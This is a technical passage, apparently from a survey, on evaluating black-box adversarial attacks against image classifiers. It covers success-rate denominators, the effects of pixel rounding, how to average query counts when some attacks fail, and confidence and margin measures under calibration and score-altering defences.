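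BlackboxBench, the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, is a less clear case. Its 1,000 ImageNet images were chosen at random, one from each class, so the standard ResNet-50 would mislabel about 239 of them. For query-based attacks, Zheng and colleagues define the success rate over "initially non-adversarial images", which is the right denominator. They also define the mean and median query counts over successful attacks.

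The zeros appear in a plot of queries per image. For score-based attacks, Zheng and colleagues recorded 0 queries for every image that "failed to be initialized", so that all 1,000 images have a value. Since these attacks must start from a correctly labelled image, the zeros are presumably the images that ResNet-50 already mislabels. For decision-based attacks, they left images that failed initialization out of the plot.

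By the stated definitions, the zeros should not affect the benchmark's main success rates or query counts. However, a separate test of how results vary between samples of images uses a formula for the mean query count that divides by all 1,000 images. If the zeros were included there, they would lower the mean by about 24% for ResNet-50. Anyone who recalculates averages from the per-image data should remove the zeros first.

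### When nearly every attack succeeds

Success rates are uninformative when they are all close to 100%. At an L-infinity limit of 32/255, every score-based attack that Zheng and colleagues tested reached 100% except NES, which reached 79%. At 1/255, none exceeded 31%. A limit between the two would separate the attacks better.

Small samples make the problem worse. If an attack succeeds on all 100 test images, its true success rate could still be as low as about 97%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 images and no failures, the lower bound is about 99.7%. Two attacks that both score 100% on 100 images could therefore have different failure rates.

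A very loose limit also makes success trivial. At an L-infinity limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any photograph into a plain grey rectangle by moving every value to 0.5. The victim model always gives this rectangle the same label, which is wrong for photographs from every class but one. In Chistyakova and Pautov's tests, the L-infinity version of HopSkipJump had a 100% success rate against ViT-B, but its mean distance from the original was 0.563, while a grey rectangle is at most 0.5 away.

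When rates are this high, researchers can lower the limit or the budget until some attacks fail, or compare distortion-query curves.

### Step size is not a perturbation limit

Guo and colleagues ran SimBA with a step size of 0.2 and no separate perturbation limit. In the single-pixel version, the step size also limits the L-infinity distance to 0.2, because the attack changes each value at most once. The L2 distance, however, grows with every kept step. In the targeted runs of up to 30,000 iterations, it is only guaranteed to stay below 0.2 × √30,000, or about 34.6. SimBA's 100% success rate in those runs is therefore not comparable with a rate measured at an L2 limit of 5.

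In SimBA-DCT, the step size does not limit the total change in either norm. The wave patterns overlap, so many small changes can add up in the same pixel. On a 224-by-224 image, one step of size 0.1 changes a pixel value by at most about 0.0009, but after 112 steps the total could pass 0.1, so enforcing an L-infinity limit of 0.1 would need a separate check.

Panebianco and colleagues list a step size and an L-infinity limit of 0.1 for SimBA, SimBA-DCT and Square Attack, but their iteration limits allowed SimBA up to 200,000 queries and Square Attack only 10,000. Square Attack failed on 13 of 150 images, and it might have succeeded on some of them with SimBA's query budget.

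### Rounding to a valid image

Many attacks produce pixel values that fall between the 256 colour levels an ordinary image file can store. Saving the image rounds each value to the nearest level, so an increase from 100 to 100.4 disappears, while an increase from 100 to 100.6 becomes a full level.

In *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem*, Bu, Duan and colleagues (2019) measured the success rates of 20 published tools before and after rounding, and found that success rates fell for 14 of them. The table shows four black-box attacks and BIM, a white-box attack that changes pixel values in whole levels.

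| Attack | Success before rounding | Success after rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 100% | 28% |
| NES | 100% | 53% |
| Bandits | 94% | 11% |
| GenAttack | 100% | 91% |
| BIM | 100% | 100% |

Bu and colleagues warn that the tools ran under different settings, so the table does not rank the attacks, but it shows how much of each attack's success depended on images that cannot be saved in an ordinary file.

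*Walking on the Edge* (2019) explains that many iterative attacks stop just past the decision boundary, where rounding the pixel values can push the image back into its true class. Rounding has little effect when the change to the image is large.

If an attack has changed most of the values in a 224-by-224 colour image, rounding typically moves the image by an L2 distance of about 0.44. Duwe and colleagues ran five attacks on ImageNet images, and the smallest change found for each image averaged 1.44. At distances that small, rounding can easily decide whether an attack succeeds.

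Rounding can also push a change past the perturbation limit. An L-infinity limit of 0.05 equals 12.75 levels. An attack that adds the full amount to a value of 100 gets 112.75, which is saved as 113, a change of 13 levels or 0.051. A limit of 12/255 avoids this. SimBA's step size of 0.2 equals 51 levels, so rounding doesn't alter the images its single-pixel version produces, as long as the original image has whole levels.

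The simplest remedy is to round every image before it reaches the victim model, during the search as well as at the end. Each query then tests an image that can be saved, and the query count includes any extra queries that rounding causes. Bu and colleagues designed a score-based attack that searches only integer pixel values, with success rates close to 100%.

JPEG compression alters an image more than rounding does. Panebianco and colleagues compressed 150 adversarial images from each attack. Only 15.33% of Square Attack's images and 2% of SimBA's lost less than 0.05 of their confidence score. If the victim model receives JPEG files, researchers should also compress the image before every query.

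## Averaging query counts when some attacks fail

Researchers stop an attack when it reaches its query budget without fooling the victim model. They then know that success on that image would take more queries than the budget allows, but not how many more, or whether the attack would ever succeed. Statisticians call such an incomplete observation a censored count. The usual mean query count leaves out censored counts.

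Suppose researchers test two attacks on the same 100 images, all of which the victim model labels correctly, with a budget of 2,000 queries per image. Attack A fools the model on 60 images with 100 queries each and fails on the other 40. Attack B fools it on the same 60 images with 90 queries each and on 30 more with 1,500 queries each, and fails on the last 10. B does at least as well as A on every image, but its mean query count over successes is 560, compared with 100 for A.

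The table gives six ways to summarise the same results.

| Summary | Formula | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over successes | queries on fooled images / fooled images | 100 | 560 |
| Median over successes | middle query count among fooled images | 100 | 90 |
| Mean on shared successes | queries on images both attacks fooled / number of those images | 100 | 90 |
| Budget-charged mean | (queries on fooled images + failures × budget) / all images | 860 | 704 |
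| Queries per success | (queries on fooled images + failures × budget) / fooled images | 1,433 | 782 |
| Success-against-queries curve | images fooled within q queries / all images, for every q | 60% from q = 100 | 60% from q = 90, 90% from q = 1,500 |

### Means and medians over successes

The mean over successes is the average number of queries an attack uses when it succeeds. It is a poor way to compare attacks because each attack's mean is taken over its own set of successes. B's mean is higher only because it includes 30 hard images on which A failed.

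Researchers could even improve B's mean by weakening the attack. With a budget of 1,000 queries, B would fail on the 30 hard images. Its success rate would fall from 90% to 60%, and its mean query count over successful attacks would fall from 560 to 90.

The median over successes ranks A and B correctly, but only because easy images make up most of B's successes. If B had fooled the 40 easy images at 90 queries each and 50 more at 1,500 each, its median would be 1,500. An attack that fooled only the 40 easy images, at 100 queries each, would have a median of 100.

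A safer version takes the median over all the images and ranks every failure last. This median is known exactly whenever the attack fools more than half of the images, because it doesn't depend on how far beyond the budget the failures lie. For A and B it is still 100 and 90. It is the number of queries that is enough for half of the images, so it doesn't reflect the difference between a 60% and a 90% success rate.

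The median over successful attacks can be very far from the median over all images. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) reported a median of 356 queries for an attack that fooled 48.0% of the images in a test on CIFAR-10. Because the attack failed on more than half the images, the median over all of them was above the budget of 20,000 queries.

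### Comparing attacks on the images they both fooled

Moon and colleagues point out that a stronger attack can have a higher mean query count because it also succeeds on difficult images just before the budget runs out. They therefore added a second mean, taken over only the images on which NES had succeeded, and called it the fairer measure. They chose NES because they considered it the weakest of the attacks they were comparing with their own.

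Their score-based attack moves every value in the image up or down by the full perturbation limit and searches for the best pattern of ups and downs, first in large blocks and then in smaller ones. The other competitor was Bandits, which speeds up gradient estimation by reusing earlier estimates and by treating neighbouring pixels alike. The CIFAR-10 victim model was adversarially trained. The budgets were 20,000 queries on CIFAR-10, 10,000 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet and 100,000 for targeted ones.

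| Test | Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Mean on images NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | NES | 29.5% | 2,872 | 2,872 |
| | Bandits | 38.6% | 1,877 | 520 |
| | Moon and colleagues' attack | 48.0% | 1,261 | 247 |
| ImageNet, untargeted | NES | 80.3% | 1,660 | 1,660 |
| | Bandits | 94.9% | 1,030 | 603 |
| | Moon and colleagues' attack | 98.5% | 722 | 376 |
| ImageNet, targeted | NES | 99.7% | 16,284 | 16,284 |
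| | Bandits | 92.3% | 26,421 | 26,421 |
| | Moon and colleagues' attack | 99.9% | 7,485 | 7,371 |

The new measure leaves the ranking unchanged in all three tests, but it changes the margins. On CIFAR-10, the attack by Moon and colleagues used 33% fewer queries than Bandits by the ordinary mean and 53% fewer on the images that NES had fooled. On ImageNet with a smaller perturbation limit of 0.01, it used 8% fewer queries than Bandits by the ordinary mean and 19% fewer by the new measure.

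A mean over shared successes is useful because it compares attacks on the same images, but it discards the hard ones. On CIFAR-10, NES failed on 705 of the 1,000 images, so the comparison uses only the remaining 295. The attack by Moon and colleagues succeeded on at least 185 of the images where NES failed, and none of these count toward its mean.

Those images also take more queries to fool. In the untargeted ImageNet test, NES failed on 1,970 of 10,000 images. If the other two attacks fooled every image that NES did, the published means imply that their extra successes averaged about 3,380 queries each for Bandits and 2,250 for Moon and colleagues' attack, which is six times the latter attack's mean on the images NES also fooled.

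Discarding hard images can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a new attack needs 110 queries on each of the 60 images where A succeeds and 150 on each of the other 40. The new attack succeeds on all 100 images, but A looks better on the 60 images where both succeed, with a mean of 100 queries against 110.

Using NES as the reference attack causes a further problem in the targeted test, where Bandits was the weakest attack. NES succeeded on 997 of the 1,000 images and Bandits on only 923, so Bandits must have failed on at least 74 images where NES succeeded. Bandits nevertheless has the same mean query count in both columns, which suggests that the calculation left those failures out. If so, the last column compares Bandits and the other attacks on different images, which is the problem it was meant to solve.

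Averaging only over images that every attack fooled would fix this, but each added attack can shrink that set. If one very weak attack fools only five images, all the others can be compared on at most those five.

### Charging failures the full budget

The budget-charged mean counts a failure as if it had succeeded on the last permitted query. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, calculate it from two published figures:

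budget-charged mean = (1 − failure rate) × mean over successes + failure rate × budget

For B, the formula gives 0.9 × 560 + 0.1 × 2,000 = 704 queries. Readers can use it to correct a paper that reports only the success rate and the mean over successes, as long as every failed run used the whole budget.

The result is the average number of queries per image for an attacker who gives up at the budget. To attack all 100 images, A makes 86,000 queries and B makes 70,400. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 images, these would cost $129 and $105.60.

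The means of 860 for A and 704 for B are lower bounds on the mean number of queries each attack would need without a budget. A's true mean would be about 860 if its 40 failures would each have succeeded on query 2,001, and B's would be 10,504 if its 10 failures would each have taken 100,000 queries. Both cases are consistent with the censored counts, so 860 and 704 rank the attacks only for attackers who stop at 2,000 queries.

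When most attacks fail, the budget also largely determines the mean. On CIFAR-10, counting each failure as the full budget gives means of about 14,900 queries for NES, 13,000 for Bandits and 11,000 for Moon and colleagues' attack. Failures account for more than 90% of each mean. By this measure, Moon and colleagues' attack uses 15% fewer queries than Bandits, compared with 53% fewer on the images that NES fooled.

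Researchers who compare numerical optimisation algorithms face the same choice, and they often count a failure as several times the budget, as *Greedy Restart Schedules* (2025) describes. With a penalty of ten times the budget, A scores 8,060 and B scores 2,504. As the multiple increases, the ranking gets closer to one based on success rate alone, and no particular multiple is correct.

### Queries per success

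Dividing all queries, including those of failed runs, by the number of successes gives 86,000 / 60 = 1,433 for A and 70,400 / 90 = 782 for B. In numerical optimisation, this ratio is called the expected running time (ERT). *Towards Dynamic Algorithm Selection for Numerical Black-Box Optimization* (2020) uses it because the plain average of the observed running times is a biased estimate of the true mean.

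The name comes from a restart strategy, which *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) states as an assumption: whenever a run fails, the user starts again until one succeeds. If each run succeeds with probability p, there are on average (1 − p)/p failures before the first success. The expected total is therefore

queries per success = mean over successes + budget × (1 − p) / p

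For A, with p = 0.6, this is 100 + 2,000 × 0.4/0.6 = 1,433.

Restarting on the same image makes sense when a run fails through bad luck, which can happen because many attacks make random choices. But A's 40 failures may be on images where it can never succeed, and restarting on one of those would use queries forever. An attacker who has to alter one particular image therefore can't rely on the figure of 1,433. It does suit an attacker who has many images, needs only one to work, and moves on to another after each failure.

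That attacker would also choose a smaller budget. If A stops after 100 queries, it uses 10,000 queries for 60 successes, or 167 per success. If B stops after 90, it uses 150 per success, compared with 782 when it continues to 2,000. *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* (2021) warns that expected running time is sensitive to the stopping rule in this way. Expected running time also has no finite value if every run fails.

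*Automated Algorithm Selection on Continuous Black-Box Problems By Combining Exploratory Landscape Analysis* (2017) calls it "very questionable" to calculate a single expected running time from different instances, even instances of the same problem. The paper criticises a competition that asked for three runs on each of five instances in 2009 and one run on each of 15 instances in 2010. It recommends running an algorithm at least five to ten times on each instance.

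The objection is stronger for photographs, which have less in common than versions of one mathematical function do. Zheng and colleagues found some images on which every attack either failed or needed a very large number of queries. The same remedy would work here. Suppose an attack runs five times on one image with a budget of 1,000 queries, succeeds after 200, 300 and 400 queries, and fails twice. The expected running time for that image is (900 + 2,000) / 3, or about 967 queries.

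The per-image figures must then be averaged across images, and *Greedy Restart Schedules* notes that a simple mean favours methods that do well on problems needing large budgets. If one attack needs 10 queries on an easy image and 1,000 on a hard one, and another needs 20 and 900, the means are 505 and 460. The second attack looks better, although it takes twice as many queries on the easy image and saves only 10% on the hard one. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 100 and 134, which favours the first attack. Another option is to divide each figure by the best known result for that image.

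A similar ratio gives very different results. To judge which victim models are hardest to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the mean query count of successful attacks by the success rate. The optimisation literature calls this measure SP1, and *Benchmarking Feature-based Algorithm Selection Systems for Black-box Numerical Optimization* states its assumption that a failed run uses as many queries as a successful one. For A the ratio is 100 / 0.6 = 167, which counts 100 queries for each of the 40 failures although each used 2,000. For B it is 560 / 0.9 = 622.

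Suppose the two sets of results come from one attack on two victim models. The attack fools the second model on every image that fools the first, with slightly fewer queries each time, and on 30 more images. SP1 would still make the second model look almost four times as hard to attack. Queries per success is 1,433 for the first model and 782 for the second, which correctly identifies the first as harder to attack.

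### Success-against-queries curves

Researchers can avoid choosing an average by plotting the share of images fooled within q queries for every q up to the budget. Attack A's curve is zero until query 100, when it jumps to 60% and stays there. Attack B's curve jumps to 60% at query 90 and to 90% at query 1,500. B's curve is never below A's, so B is at least as good at every budget up to 2,000.

Most of the other summaries can be read from the curve. The median over all images is where it crosses 50%. The budget-charged mean is the area above the curve, up to the budget. For B, 100% of the images remain unfooled for the first 90 queries, 40% for the next 1,410 and 10% for the last 500:

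90 × 1 + 1,410 × 0.4 + 500 × 0.1 = 704

Dividing this area by the final success rate gives the queries per success. An attack whose curve is never below another's therefore does at least as well on all three of these measures. Its mean over successes can still be worse, as A and B show.

Flipping the curve upside down gives a survival curve like those used in medical statistics, with images not yet fooled in place of surviving patients. A patient who is still alive when a trial ends has a censored survival time. The area under the survival curve up to a fixed time is the restricted mean survival time, and the budget-charged mean is the same quantity measured in queries instead of days.

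Survival analysis can also handle runs that stop at different points, for example because a service blocks the attacker's account. Suppose an attack runs on ten images. It fools four within 100 queries, the service cuts off two runs at 300, and one of the remaining four succeeds at 500. Counting the interrupted runs as failures gives a success rate of 50%, and dropping them gives 62.5%. The Kaplan–Meier method includes each run for as long as it lasted. After 100 queries, 60% of the images remain unfooled. At query 500, one of the four runs still going succeeds, which leaves 60% × 3/4 = 45% unfooled and gives an estimated success rate of 55%. The estimate is valid only if the interruptions were unrelated to how hard the images were to fool.

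Black-box optimisation has an even closer counterpart. *COCO* (2016), which describes a widely used benchmarking platform, measures running time in function evaluations, the equivalent of queries, and plots the distribution of running times. It aims to support statements such as "algorithm A is seven times faster than algorithm B". On an attack curve, this is a horizontal comparison of the queries two attacks need to reach the same success rate, whereas a vertical comparison gives their success rates at the same budget.

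COCO's plots can also combine several targets. As *Characterization of Constrained Continuous Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) explains, they show the share of all targets that an algorithm has reached within a given budget. This would suit attacks that gradually shrink the change to an image. In the earlier five-image example, distance limits of 10 and 5 give ten targets, one for each combination of image and limit. The attack had reached one of them after 100 queries, four after 500 and seven after 2,000. However, the result depends on which limits the researchers choose.

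Curves can cross, so they do not always show which attack is better. Attack C succeeds on 75 of the 100 images, using 200 queries for each, and fails on the rest. The table compares C with B, assuming that neither attack succeeds on any more images between 2,000 and 5,000 queries.

| Budget | Success rate, B | Success rate, C | Budget-charged mean, B | Budget-charged mean, C | Queries per success, B | Queries per success, C |
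|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0% | 94 | 100 | 157 | none |
| 1,000 | 60% | 75% | 454 | 400 | 757 | 533 |
| 2,000 | 90% | 75% | 704 | 650 | 782 | 867 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 75% | 1,004 | 1,400 | 1,116 | 1,867 |

B leads at a budget of 100 queries, C leads at 1,000, and B leads again at 5,000. At 2,000, B has the higher success rate and needs fewer queries per success, but C has the lower mean when each failed attack is counted as using the full budget. No single ranking of B and C holds at every budget, but an attacker who knows their budget can use the curves to choose between them.

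Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly compared their attack, SignHunter, with Bandits on ImageNet under an L2 limit, plotting the mean queries per successful image needed to reach each success rate. The curves crossed at a success rate of about 35%, with SignHunter needing fewer queries below that rate and Bandits needing fewer above it. In the untargeted ImageNet test by Moon and colleagues, their attack found adversarial images consistently faster than NES and Bandits, so the ranking there does not depend on the choice of average.

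A curve ends at the query budget, so it doesn't show whether the remaining images need a few more queries or can't be fooled at all. It also doesn't show which images each attack fooled. Two attacks with identical curves that end at 50% could have fooled the same half of the images or opposite halves, and in the second case an attacker who tried both would succeed on every image. Publishing the query count and outcome for each image would show which images each attack fooled and let readers calculate any of the other summaries.

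### What papers from 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers still use almost the same name for different averages. In the 2025 version of their benchmark, Zheng and colleagues plot success rate against queries for score-based attacks, alongside the mean and median query counts over successful attacks.

*Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate, mean and median query counts, and some curves, with a budget of 1,000 queries. It doesn't state how it treats failures, but the mean must exclude them in at least one case. Against Swin-T, a transformer classifier, on CIFAR-10, the decision-based attack ADBA failed on 61% of the images. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries would make the mean at least 613, but the reported mean is 154. It is harder to explain why the paper gives MCG a median of 0 queries for targeted attacks on all six ImageNet victim models, since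 every success should take at least one query.

Chistyakova and Pautov average over all target images instead. Their mean for Square Attack is exactly 500 queries, the whole budget, on both ResNet-50, where the attack nearly always succeeded, and ViT-B, where it usually failed. Apparently every run used the full budget, even after a success, so the mean reflects the query limit rather than the number of queries the attack needed.

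Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *STROKE*, state that they count each failed attack as using the full query budget. Their attack, also called STROKE, covers small parts of an image with thin coloured rectangles. They compared it with two other patch attacks, IMPACT and Patch-RS, on the same images and hardware, with a budget of 10,000 queries.

The table gives all three means for the untargeted results of both papers. Li and colleagues published the mean over successes, and Gupta and colleagues published the budget-charged mean. The other values are calculated with the formulas above. JAD, Li and colleagues' own attack, uses an image generator to produce adversarial examples, as CDMA does.

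| Test | Attack | Success rate | Mean over successes | Budget-charged mean | Queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Swin-T | ADBA | 38.65% | 154 | 673 | 1,742 |
| | RayS | 96.22% | 311 | 337 | 351 |
| | CDMA | 94.08% | 6 | 65 | 69 |
| | JAD | 97.17% | 8 | 36 | 37 |
| Gupta and colleagues, ResNet-50 | IMPACT | 95.8% | 437 | 839 | 876 |
| | STROKE | 98.4% | 646 | 796 | 809 |
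| | Patch-RS | 92.4% | 863 | 1,557 | 1,685 |

In three of these comparisons, the winner depends on the choice of mean. ADBA appears to need half as many queries as RayS when only successes count, but it needs twice as many once its failures are included. CDMA is ahead of JAD only in the mean over successes, so Li and colleagues' choice of average made their own attack look worse. IMPACT also beats STROKE in the mean over successes but loses on the other two measures.

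The choice of budget also matters in Gupta and colleagues' main comparison, which takes its figures for the rival attacks from the IMPACT paper. On ResNet-50, with about 2% of the image covered, IMPACT has the lower budget-charged mean at a budget of 5,000 queries (676, against 700 for STROKE), but STROKE has the lower mean at 10,000 (796, against 1,044 for IMPACT). On VGG-16, STROKE's mean is the same at both budgets because it fooled every image.

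Part of that reversal probably wasn't caused by the budget. IMPACT had failed on 5.8% of the images after 5,000 queries. If the 10,000-query runs had continued the 5,000-query ones, those images could have added at most 0.058 × 5,000 = 290 queries to the mean. The actual increase was 368, so the two means must come from separate searches or from different ways of counting. When Gupta and colleagues ran IMPACT themselves, its mean at 10,000 queries was 839, and STROKE's lead shrank from 248 queries to 43.

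## Change in confidence as a measure of attack strength

Success rates and query counts record whether the victim model's label changed, and after how many queries. If two attacks both fail on an image, these measures do not distinguish between them, even if one nearly succeeded. The victim model's probabilities give more detail. The survey *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) lists both confidence scores and success rate as common measures of effectiveness.

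### Three quantities called confidence

Write p_k for the probability that the victim model gives to class k, and y for the true class. Papers on "confidence" may then mean any of the following:

- confidence drop = p_y on the original image − p_y on the altered image
- wrong-class confidence = the highest p_k on the altered image among all classes except y
- margin = p_y on the altered image − wrong-class confidence

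In a targeted attack, the wrong class is the target class. A negative margin in an untargeted attack means that the predicted label is wrong. The table applies the three measures to the earlier stop sign, using invented results for three attacks. "Yield" is the wrong class with the highest confidence throughout.

| | Stop | Yield | All others together | Confidence drop | Margin | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
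| Original | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | – | 0.83 | stop |
| Attack A | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.02 | stop |
| Attack B | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | stop |
| Attack C | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 | −0.05 | yield |

Attack B caused the largest drop, but it spread the lost probability over many classes and is further from changing the label than attack A. Only attack C succeeded. The predicted label must be right if the true-class probability is above 0.5, and wrong if it is below 1 divided by the number of classes. Between these values, the label also depends on the probabilities of the other classes.

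Definitions of the margin also vary. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) measures it from a fixed reference label, so it turns negative when the attack succeeds. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the second-highest probability from the highest, whichever classes these are. This margin is never negative, and a value of 0.4 could come from a correct or an incorrect prediction. Zheng and colleagues replace negative margins with zero, so their measure doesn't count any progress an attack makes beyond the first wrong label.

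Attacks differ in the quantity they try to change. SimBA lowers the true-class probability, while Square Attack lowers the margin. Ranking attacks by the drop in either quantity therefore favours the attack that targets it.

### Progress on images not yet fooled

Measuring confidence is mainly useful for seeing progress on images where the attack failed, but some published measures leave those images out. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (Guo, Bao and colleagues, 2021) gives formulas for the average true-class confidence, the average wrong-class confidence and the average gap between the wrong class and the class with the next-highest confidence, all computed over successful attacks only. *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) averages wrong-class confidence in the same way.

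Suppose two attacks fool a model on the same five images out of ten, and both leave its confidence in the true class at 0.30 on each of those images. On the other five, the first attack leaves confidence at 0.85 and the second at 0.52. The average confidence over successes is 0.30 for both attacks. Over all ten images, it is 0.575 for the first and 0.41 for the second, because the second attack lowered confidence more on the images where both failed.

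An attack that nearly succeeds may be stuck, so a larger query budget does not guarantee success. Guo and colleagues, who introduced SimBA, found that true-class probability fell more steeply along wave patterns than along single pixels, yet the wave-pattern version failed more often in the targeted tests. Fast early progress helps explain why an attack needs few queries, but it is less useful for predicting the attack's final success rate.

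### How calibration changes the size of a drop

A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(z_k) / sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j

With two classes, the true class has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where the gap is the true class's logit minus the other class's logit. Dividing all logits by the same positive number, called the temperature, changes the probabilities but not the order of the classes, so the predicted labels stay the same.

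Developers use temperature to calibrate a model. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.80. Because temperature changes a model's confidence but not its decisions, two victim models can make identical decisions and still differ widely in confidence.

Suppose an attack cuts the logit gap from 10 to 3. The table shows how the same altered image changes the probabilities output by four victim models that differ only in logit scale.

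| Logits | Gap before and after | True-class probability before | True-class probability after | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 5 | 50 and 15 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0000003 |
| Unchanged | 10 and 3 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Divided by 5 | 2 and 0.6 | 0.881 | 0.646 | 0.235 |
| Divided by 20 | 0.5 and 0.15 | 0.622 | 0.537 | 0.085 |

In every row, the attack has closed 70% of the gap, and the label changes when the gap reaches zero. With the logits unchanged, confidence has fallen by only 9% of the amount needed to change the label, compared with 62% when the logits are divided by 5. The drop in confidence shrinks again at a divisor of 20 because the victim model was not very confident before the attack.

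Confidence drops are comparable between attacks on the same images and victim model, but not across victim models. If an attack causes a mean drop of 0.05 on one model and 0.24 on another, the second model may simply be less confident.

Calibration can also change how often an attack succeeds. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on text classifiers, using film reviews and TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. The ordinary classifier's accuracy under attack was 17.8%. When they changed only its temperature, raising its average confidence on clean reviews from 97.08% to 99.98%, its accuracy under attack rose to 54.4%. An attacker who recalibrated the scores before searching brought it back to 17.8%. Changing the temperature does not change the classifier's decision on any given review, so the extra robustness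 came entirely from scores that made the attacker's search harder.

### Margins in logits

Measuring the margin in logits avoids part of this problem. Logits do not flatten out as probabilities do near 0 and 1, so a fall of 7, such as from 10 to 3, counts the same wherever it starts. Researchers can use this measure even if the victim model returns only probabilities, because the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities equals the gap between their logits. For the original stop sign, the gap is ln(0.90 / 0.07), or about 2.55. The model must return both probabilities, with enough digits to calculate the gap accurately.

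The change in the logit gap still depends on the scale of the logits. If every logit is divided by 5, the same attack reduces the gap by 1.4 instead of 7. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) removes this dependence by dividing the gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits. If an attack changes three logits from 10, 0 and −5 to 3, 0 and −5, the ratio falls from 10/15 = 0.67 to 3/8 = 0.38. Dividing every logit by 5 leaves both ratios unchanged.

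Croce and Hein designed the ratio to guide white-box attacks. On the models they tested, attacks guided by the plain logit margin did up to 21% worse than those guided by the ratio, and never more than 5% better. When used to measure progress, the ratio corrects for temperature, but separately trained models differ in much more than temperature, so two models with equal ratios are not necessarily equally close to being fooled.

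### Scores that a defender has altered

Some defences falsify the scores without changing the predicted labels. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) multiplies the logits by a new random number for each query. If there are two classes and the true class's logit is 2 higher, a multiplier of 0.5 gives the true class a probability of 0.731, and a multiplier of 10 gives it 1.000. Sending the same image twice could therefore show a drop in confidence of 0.27 without any attack.

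On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000 cut Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 43%. The mean query count for successful attacks also fell, from 115 to 92, presumably because the attack succeeded mainly on easy images. An attacker can average repeated queries to reduce the randomness. In a separate test with multipliers between 0.5 and 10, using ten queries per step instead of one raised the success rate from 40% to 55%.

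Fu and colleagues use a fixed rule instead of random numbers, so repeating a query does not help the attacker. In one of their illustrated settings, a true margin of 6.8 is returned as 0.36 and a true margin of 5.2 as 0.84, so the returned margin rises even though the attack has made progress. Javeri and colleagues also alter the probabilities by a fixed rule, which they design so that the gradient an attacker estimates points away from the useful direction.

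Good calibration does not rule out such tricks. An earlier defence, from *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), makes the margin rise and fall in waves as an attack progresses. In tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, it improved calibration on ResNet-18, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.027 to 0.022. Calibration is measured over many images, so it is weak evidence of whether a small change in one image's score is genuine.

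This defence is weaker against an attacker who knows about it. Dashtbani and colleagues modified Square Attack to reverse direction whenever it got stuck, which raised its success rate from 46% to 81%. The mean number of queries per successful attack also rose, from 115 to 2,946. Researchers who run the victim model themselves should calculate confidence drops from its true scores, even if the attack receives only altered scores.

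### Stopping at the first wrong label

Because SimBA and Square Attack stop at the first wrong label, their final confidence mostly reflects where they stopped. Suppose an image starts with a logit gap of 3 and each kept step reduces the gap by 0.1. The attack first changes the label after 31 steps, at a gap of −0.1, with a confidence drop of 0.48. If the same algorithm ran for 60 steps, the gap would be −3 and the drop 0.91.

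Among attacks that stop as soon as they cross the decision boundary, a larger drop in confidence may only reflect a larger last step. An attack that reduces the gap by 2 per step would overshoot the boundary and stop at −1, with a drop of 0.68.

Some attacks are designed to continue after the label has changed. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) adapts six score-based attacks, including SimBA and Square Attack, to an objective that still rewards a higher wrong-class probability after that point. ECLIPSE, described earlier, continues until the probability of its target class passes 0.5. Differences in final confidence between these attacks and ordinary SimBA would reflect both the stopping rule and the quality of the search. The same caution applies to the low true-class confidence that *Black-box Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicle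 Technology* presents as an advantage of its modified SimBA.

For a fair comparison, researchers can run every attack for the same number of queries and measure the model's confidence at the end. Alternatively, they can count the queries each attack needs to reach a stated level, such as a true-class probability below 0.1. If the attacks stopped at the first wrong label, the model's confidence is still informative on the images that none of them fooled.

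### Rounded and saturated scores

A score-based attack relies on small changes in confidence, and rounding can hide them. Suppose a service rounds probabilities to two decimals and an image has a logit gap of 10. The service reports 1.00 for the true class until the gap falls to about 5.3. If each single-pixel step can reduce the gap by only 0.5, SimBA detects no improvement and discards every direction, so the image never changes, even though half of the tries may have reduced the gap.

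On the victim model with logits divided by 5, the same step reduces the gap from 2 to 1.9. The true-class probability falls from 0.881 to 0.870, which rounds to a change from 0.88 to 0.87, so SimBA keeps the step. The attack works here, after failing completely before, because the calibration is different.

Unrounded scores can have the same problem. Computers often store probabilities as 32-bit numbers, which round anything within about 0.00000003 of 1 to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens once the logit gap exceeds about 17. Croce and Hein describe the same effect in white-box attacks, where the gradient becomes exactly zero. The wrong-class probability may still be usable, because the same format can store very small numbers accurately. At a gap of 20, this probability is about 0.000000002, and its logarithm still rises by 0.5 when the gap falls by 0.5.

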